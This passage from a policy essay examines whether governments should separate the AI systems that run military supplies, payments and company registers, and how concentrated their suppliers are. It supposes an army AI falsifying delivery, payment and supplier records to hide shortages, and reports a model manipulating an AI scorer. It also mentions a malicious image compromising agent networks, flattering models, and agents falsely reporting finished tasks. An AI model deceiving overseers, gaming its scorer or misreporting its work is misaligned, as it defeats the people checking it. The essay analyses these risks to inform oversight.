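| Human operators | One official's corruption or bad judgement | A flaw that no operator can see |
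| Authority to shut down | One official's refusal to stop a system | Harm done before anyone notices |

Separate credentials are probably the best place to start, because a ministry can limit what its AI may open or change without buying a second model. Separate models matter more for limiting damage from hidden flaws, provided they don't share a base model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) recommends documenting how datasets, models and products depend on each other, which would help a government check for a shared base model.

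Separate human operators help only if they are willing to override the AI. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues recount that the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

The authority to shut down an AI should be treated differently from the rest of the list. If only the defence ministry can stop the army's AI, separation has removed a safeguard, because outsiders who notice a problem can't shut it down. Giving a second body the same power fixes this, but an enemy could then also disable the army's AI during an attack by deceiving or hacking that second body.

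### An example with three arrangements

A country that uses AI to manage army supplies, government payments and the official register of companies could set it up in at least three ways. In the first, one model does all three jobs through a single account. In the second, one developer supplies three models, each using a different ministry's credentials. In the third, three developers each supply a model, but all three models run on one company's cloud.

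Suppose the army's model has learned to conceal shortages before an inspection. When a base runs low on fuel, the model records a delivery that never happened. If the same model also handles finance and administration, it can record a payment and register a fictitious supplier, so an inspector who compares the three sets of records will find that they agree.

In the second arrangement, the developer may have trained all three models in the same way, so all three may hide shortages. But the army's model can't edit the other ministries' records. Unless the models coordinate, an inspector will find a recorded delivery with no matching payment, from a company that doesn't exist. Separate credentials can therefore expose a flaw even if all three models share it. In the third arrangement, the other two models are less likely to have the flaw, so the inspector could use one of them to search for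 mismatches, though the base is still short of fuel in all three arrangements.

In the first arrangement, one stolen credential would give a thief access to everything. In the second, a credential from the payments ministry would open only the payments system, but one from the developer's administrators might open all three systems. In the third, a developer's credential would open only one system, but a cloud administrator's might open them all. The ministries could reduce this last risk by encrypting their data with keys that the cloud company doesn't hold, but the data would still have to be readable while the models use it.

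**A bad update.** In the first arrangement, an update that makes the model less honest affects all three functions on the same day. In the second, a mistake in one model's training affects only one ministry, but a faulty tool or filter that the developer adds to every model affects all three. In the third, each developer's update affects only one function. A bad update to the cloud could interrupt all three but wouldn't change the models' goals.

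| | One model, one account | Three models, one developer | Three developers, one cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | In all three functions, and false records can match | Possibly in all three, but false records may conflict | Less likely to be in all three, and false records may conflict |
| Most dangerous stolen key | The government's account | The developer's administrator key | The cloud's administrator key |
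| Bad update that reaches all three | Any update to the model | An update to a component the models share | An update to the cloud |

Each of these changes removes one shared cause of failure but leaves another. A government can also reduce the danger from updates without changing suppliers. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing updates gradually, and perhaps requiring the most important systems to update at different times. The country in the example could update the AI for its company register first, then wait two weeks before updating the AI for payments and army supplies. This would also delay urgent security fixes.

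### Limiting the spread or checking the work

A government with three AI suppliers can assign a different one to each function or use all three in every function. Separating them limits the spread of damage, but leaves each function without a second model to check the work. Using all three everywhere provides that check, but gives each supplier's model access to the army, the treasury and administrative records.

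prue proposes "ensemble governance", in which officials compare advice from several different models before making critical decisions, with stricter requirements for national security and the courts than for less important work. But in one of prue's hypothetical scenarios, several governments' AI systems all mistake military drills for preparations for war because their training was so similar.

A compromise is to let each model act in one function and only review in another. Suppose developer A's model runs army supplies and B's reviews it, B's model runs payments and C's reviews it, and C's model runs the register and A's reviews it. If each model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned and an aligned reviewer always stops a misaligned actor, the chance that a misaligned actor goes unstopped in at least one function is 2.8%, compared with 27.1% without reviewers. If an aligned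 reviewer succeeds only 80% of the time, the chance rises to about 7.7%.

The reviewers weaken the separation of data, since B's model must see the army's records as well as the payments. The reviewers should be able to pause an action but not start one. Even with that limit, a misaligned reviewer could block legitimate orders or leak what it reads to an outsider.

An AI reviewer can also become a target of manipulation. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate other models. They asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, but never when told that people would. The model was old and the documents described the trick, so the 4% figure is a poor guide to what current systems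 would do. But the result is a reason to let a human or a fixed rule make some of the checks.

### Weaker systems and scattered warnings

If a government must use a different model in each function, at least one function won't have the best model. A less capable model may make more ordinary mistakes and may also be less well aligned. These drawbacks matter less for routine work, where a smaller specialized system may be adequate and easier to audit.

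Warning signs may also end up in different agencies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI agent is secretly buying equipment through the government. The army receives an unexpected delivery, the treasury sees a series of small payments, and the register lists a new supplier. Suppose also that each sign is five times as likely if the scheme exists as if it doesn't, and that the signs are otherwise unrelated. An agency that sees only one sign should then put the probability of a scheme at about 5%, while someone who sees all three should put it at about 56%.

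A central office that received reports from every agency could make this connection, but it would need access to all their records. If it used one model to read them, that model would span all three functions. Read-only access would make the model safer, but a flaw in it could still hide the pattern from the people relying on it.

Testing each system separately has a similar weakness, because models that each look safe in their own tests can be dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which dividing a cyberattack into steps and giving them to different models made the attack possible.

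### The flash crash

Separate systems can also cause harm by reacting to each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

According to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), one investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 stock index. An automated program sold them at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other programs trade rapidly with each other, volume rises even though nobody new wants to buy. At eight times the volume, a program with this rule sells eight times as fast.

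Bart Chilton, one of the regulators' commissioners, emphasized that there was no single culprit. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he describes how arbitragers, traders who profit from price differences between markets, spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. High-frequency trading programs made the crash worse, although later research cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that they didn't cause it.

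Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found evidence that losing connections between markets contributed to the Flash Crash, which weakens what seems to be an argument for cutting the connections between systems. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that trading links between markets broke down just before prices collapsed, and that the stocks whose links failed first were the first to crash. Sellers in a market that had lost its links could reach only local buyers, which Yueshen estimates cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. *The Flash Crash*, their paper, calls the evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen acknowledges that nobody fully understands the cause.

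Connections matter in both accounts, but the two lead to different advice. A link between ministries can spread an error or bring help. If a government cut the army's AI off from the treasury, a bad order couldn't automatically trigger a payment, but the army might also be unable to buy fuel in an emergency.

Emergency stops can also conflict. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the New York Stock Exchange slowed some trading while other exchanges carried on, and that the head of the SEC said differing rules had made the disruption worse. A five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked better, and prices stabilized afterwards. Ministries would need to agree in advance what the others should do when one stops its AI.

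The trading programs broadly did what their owners had told them to do, so they weren't misaligned in the sense used here. Hammond and colleagues argue that future AI agents could likewise produce a disaster together even if each served its owner faithfully. For example, a treasury AI might delay payments to save cash. Suppliers would then slow their deliveries, and the army's AI would order more in case of a shortage. The larger bills would lead the treasury's AI to delay payments further. One model with information from both functions might avoid this loop, which is an advantage of centralization.

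Messages between systems can spread deliberate attacks too. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious image compromised a simulated network of up to a million agents through their normal conversations. The number of steps needed to compromise the network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, 20 steps would reach a million. Using different models would help only if the same message didn't fool them all.

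The stock market recovered much of its loss within the hour, but the damage from a military exchange might be permanent. prue warns of "flash wars", in which AI systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, and cites a study of simulated wargames in which all five language models tested showed some form of escalation. Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing systems to pause, or return to earlier behaviour, when their interactions pass a set limit. Such limits are easier to impose within one government than between enemies, because each side may be unwilling to pause first.

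### Dividing control among people

Separate AI systems offer little protection if one person commands them all. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, which would let a much smaller group seize power.

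*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules divide control within the military, whereas functional separation would leave one model in charge of all the weapons. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that government AI follow the law and not serve partisan interests, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems. Their proposal that legislatures build their own technical expertise would provide some of the outside scrutiny that functional separation within the executive branch lacks.

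The recommendations protect better against a human plot than against misalignment. If ten commanders each control a tenth of the army's AI, none of them can stage a coup alone. But a flaw could still affect the whole army if all ten use the same model, or if they use models from different providers that fail together.

Using AI to seize power could also make misalignment more dangerous. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and other critical work, and they might have few loyal humans to supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have removed many of the people who could have stopped it.

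## How separate are military, financial and administrative AI today?

Military, financial and administrative AI have separate buyers and rules, but they share several suppliers. Google and Microsoft sell to all three functions, and OpenAI's models are used in at least two. No regulator seems to measure how far the three functions depend on the same models. The comparison has to combine evidence from different countries, because the most detailed information on military and administrative contracts is American, while the rules on financial suppliers are British and European.

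### Eight suppliers for the Pentagon

On 1 May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Under Secretary Emil Michael said the aim was "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

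The eight companies mostly do different jobs. In a commentary for Federal News Network, the technology researcher Roslyn Layton expects connectivity from SpaceX, chips from NVIDIA, frontier models from OpenAI and Google, models with public weights from Reflection, and large-scale deployment from Microsoft, Oracle and AWS. She argues that no company owns the whole system, so the Pentagon depends less on any one.

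That is true of bargaining power but not of reliability. An officer who uses AI on a classified network needs a working connection, cloud, chips and model all at once. If each comes from a single company and has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Any of four companies could also withdraw, instead of just one. But if one did, the Pentagon would have to replace only one layer instead of four.

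Redundancy comes from having a substitute within a layer. If the officer could switch between two models that fail independently, the chance of a failure would fall from 3.9% to 3.0%. The remaining risk would come almost entirely from the other three layers.

For misalignment, the relevant number is how many models there are, since cables and chips have no goals. At least three of the eight companies have well-known frontier models: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its model Grok. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary. So the eight suppliers may provide only three or four models. If three models' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the figure Begin and colleagues found between small models from different developers, the three would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent models.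 The correlation could be very different on military tasks.

### Which models are real alternatives?

A second model can replace the first only if it is authorized to run on the same network and people have tried it on the same work. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in May it was unclear whether all eight companies had full authorization for classified networks, and that some were still finalizing their contracts. By September the Pentagon was better able to switch models, at least on the Maven targeting platform, where staff had used both ChatGPT and Grok.

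GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, was slower to add alternatives. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model, and by July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). For almost nine months, a flaw in Gemini could have affected everyone who used the platform.

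Staff can now move an ordinary question from one model to another. They can also build custom versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms, and these will probably be harder to move. As an office builds more of them, Gemini and Grok become less useful as backups for its work.

Warren asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a task and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She complained that it had offered only usage as evidence of success. Her questions were mainly about preventing misuse and protecting civilians, but the answers would also show whether the Pentagon has real redundancy.

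In October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI gets onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider a common security authorization that several military departments and intelligence organizations could accept. This would make it quicker to bring in a substitute, but it would also mean fewer separate reviews of each model, so a flaw that one review missed could reach every department that relied on that review.

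### Several models on one platform

Even where the military can choose between models, those models may all run on one company's software. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development. Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and uses tools including language models from several developers to turn that data into targeting recommendations.

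If Maven wrongly listed a school as a barracks, ChatGPT and Grok would both read that entry, and an officer who asked both would get the same wrong answer. Using different models can still help when one model's weights are flawed, but the models can't correct a false record without another source of information.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. They accept that this would bring inefficiencies and upfront costs. Government experts who understood the data could check Maven's output without depending on Palantir. But if the government replaced Maven with a single platform of its own, every model would still read the same records.

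Soltys (2026) recommends open standards and containerization, which packages software so that it can run on different clouds. These measures make it easier to switch clouds but help less with switching models, because a workflow tuned to one model may behave differently with another even if the software around it runs perfectly.

### Financial regulators and shared suppliers

Financial regulators seem to have studied dependence on shared suppliers more systematically than military and administrative bodies have. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, identified dependence on a few outside providers as a key vulnerability of AI. A year later it examined how authorities could monitor this dependence, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

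The Financial Stability Board's consultation document *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) proposes 12 practices for banks and other financial institutions. The law firm Orrick (2026) lists model selection, explainability, human oversight, supply chain concentration and business continuity among the subjects the practices cover. The first three could help a bank notice a misaligned model. However, the Board's decisions aren't binding.

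The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of financial firms, found that the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. But foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that includes language models, made up only 17% of AI uses in 2024, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of how concentrated the supply of frontier models is today. Counting suppliers could also miss that two products share a base model.

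Regulators also worry that firms using similar models will act alike. If ten banks' models all rate the same bond as too risky, the banks may all sell it on the same morning. The price would then fall, and the models may treat the fall as further evidence of risk. This could happen without any model being misaligned, but a flaw shared by several banks' models could also trigger it. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England described its AI Consortium's work on concentration among outside model providers and on contagion that AI speeds up.

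The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It described AI developments as a growing threat to financial stability, partly because they connect firms through common technologies and providers. The report therefore covers misalignment and shared suppliers in the same official risk assessment, although the rules in force still deal mainly with disruption.

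### DORA and the UK regime

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European supervisors directly oversee technology companies that the financial sector depends on. The supervisors collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, assessed which suppliers were critical, and published a first list of 19 on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the supervisors considered each supplier's importance to the system, how easily customers could replace it, and concentration risk.

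The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups the 19 into cloud companies, data centres, network and infrastructure providers, and suppliers of specialized financial technology. AI developers aren't a category, though the law doesn't seem to rule them out. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists exemptions for suppliers such as financial firms that serve other financial firms, companies that serve only their own group, and purely domestic providers. None would obviously exclude OpenAI or Anthropic if enough European banks came to depend on them.

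Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' advice, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The first four companies, designated from 13 July 2026, were the European or British arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must assess themselves and attend review meetings every year, according to the law firm Linklaters.

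All four are cloud and technology providers, and no company is on the British list as an AI developer. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The law doesn't limit the number of designations, so the Treasury could still add the AI providers.

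Adding OpenAI to the list of critical third parties wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to check its models' goals. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms. A misaligned model could still appear resilient if it answered every request on time. Running the same model in a second data centre could make the service more resilient without correcting the model's goals.

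A resilience rule could discourage the right response to misalignment. According to a summary by the trade association UK Finance, a July assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treated frontier AI providers as a possible source of disruption to many firms at once, including through a precautionary shutdown of a service they share. If a developer discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, shutting it down might be safest, but doing so would cause the kind of outage that regulators want to avoid.

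Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, doesn't want to begin with formal regulation of AI. In September he wrote that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. His main concern was cyber risk, but a regulator would also need points of intervention to contain a misaligned model. If regulators wait, banks may come to depend on a few models before anyone has the authority to intervene.

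### A dollar per agency

American civilian agencies can buy AI for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, arranged access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and to Gemini for 47 cents, as part of a programme called OneGov. By May 2026, 3.4 million government users had gained access through more than 120 agency orders, according to the procurement lawyer Michael Garland. That is slightly more than the estimated size of the federal workforce, though not everyone with access necessarily uses the models.

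At these prices an agency could have had all three models for $2.47, so cost did not prevent agencies from keeping backups. President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products removed one of the three, at least for a time.

Garland objects that the low prices will lead to lock-in. He compares them to the early days of Microsoft's relationship with the government, and points out that the Department of Veterans Affairs now pays Microsoft $930 million a year. An agency owns its documents and can take them elsewhere, but it can't move a fine-tuned model or a custom agent from one company's platform to another's. Garland sees no realistic date by which it could.

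Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, filed protests against the deals for a similar reason. The deals generally cover the chat window but not the API, the connection that lets an agency's own software send work to a model. With API access to several models, an agency could send the same case to two of them and compare the answers automatically, instead of having staff copy each case by hand. The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests in December on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on lock-in.

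Garland also predicts "emotional incumbency", in which AI tools that flatter their users may win their loyalty and make it painful for an agency to switch. He is worried about prices, but the effect may matter more for misalignment. OpenAI had to correct excessive flattery in GPT-4o, and a model with that flaw could make its users reluctant to replace it.

One federal rule does cover how models behave. Under a White House memo of December 2025, agencies must require new language models to be truthful and politically neutral, and can end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a violation. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that companies reselling another developer's model may have to disclose any fine-tuning or filters they have added. This could help an agency see how much two products with the same base model differ. A model that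 falsely reported that it had finished a task might well break the truthfulness rule, but someone would have to notice the false report first. The memo also exempts national security systems, where an undetected flaw could do the most harm.

Agents would make these questions more urgent because they carry out tasks as well as answer prompts. The Pentagon says GenAI.mil users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. That is hard to reconcile with the official who complained to Vincent in September of being unable to build agents there. Perhaps the Pentagon counts simple assistants that the official wouldn't call agents. The United Arab Emirates plans to run many government services through agents. If it does, whether the agents share a model and credentials will matter more than how many services they run.

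### Who appears in all three?

The table shows where four of the companies appear.

| Company | US military | UK and EU finance | US civilian administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, agreement for classified networks | Its cloud is under both regimes | Gemini through OneGov |
| Microsoft | Agreement for classified networks | Under both regimes | Large software contracts |
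| OpenAI | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and Maven | Under neither regime | ChatGPT through OneGov |
| Anthropic | Ordered removed, but possibly still in some use | Under neither regime | Claude through OneGov, until the February order |

Google has the widest reach because it supplies both models and cloud services. AWS and Oracle are on the military and financial lists and also sell cloud services to civilian agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic may be as important to banks as the cloud companies are, but official lists of critical suppliers wouldn't show it.

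Overlap like this can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the army, the treasury and the company registry each consider several suppliers and choose a model separately, with a 70% chance of choosing the best-known model, a 20% chance of the second and a 10% chance of the third. All three will choose the same model about 35% of the time.

British regulators could not easily detect this because they oversee only services to finance, "not firms' wider operations", according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In the United States, GSA has published the number of OneGov orders, but Warren was still asking for the Pentagon's contracts in July. Britain and the EU have agreed to coordinate their oversight of critical technology companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With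 EU* (2026). That agreement connects regulators in different countries, but all of them supervise finance.

DORA's registers would be a good template for a government that wanted to measure the overlap. Each ministry could list its AI contracts in the same format, adding the base model, its version, the platform and cloud it runs on, and what it has permission to change. One office could then see whether a single update would reach the army, the payments system and the company register on the same day. The full register would show an attacker which model to target, so the government would probably have to keep parts of it secret.
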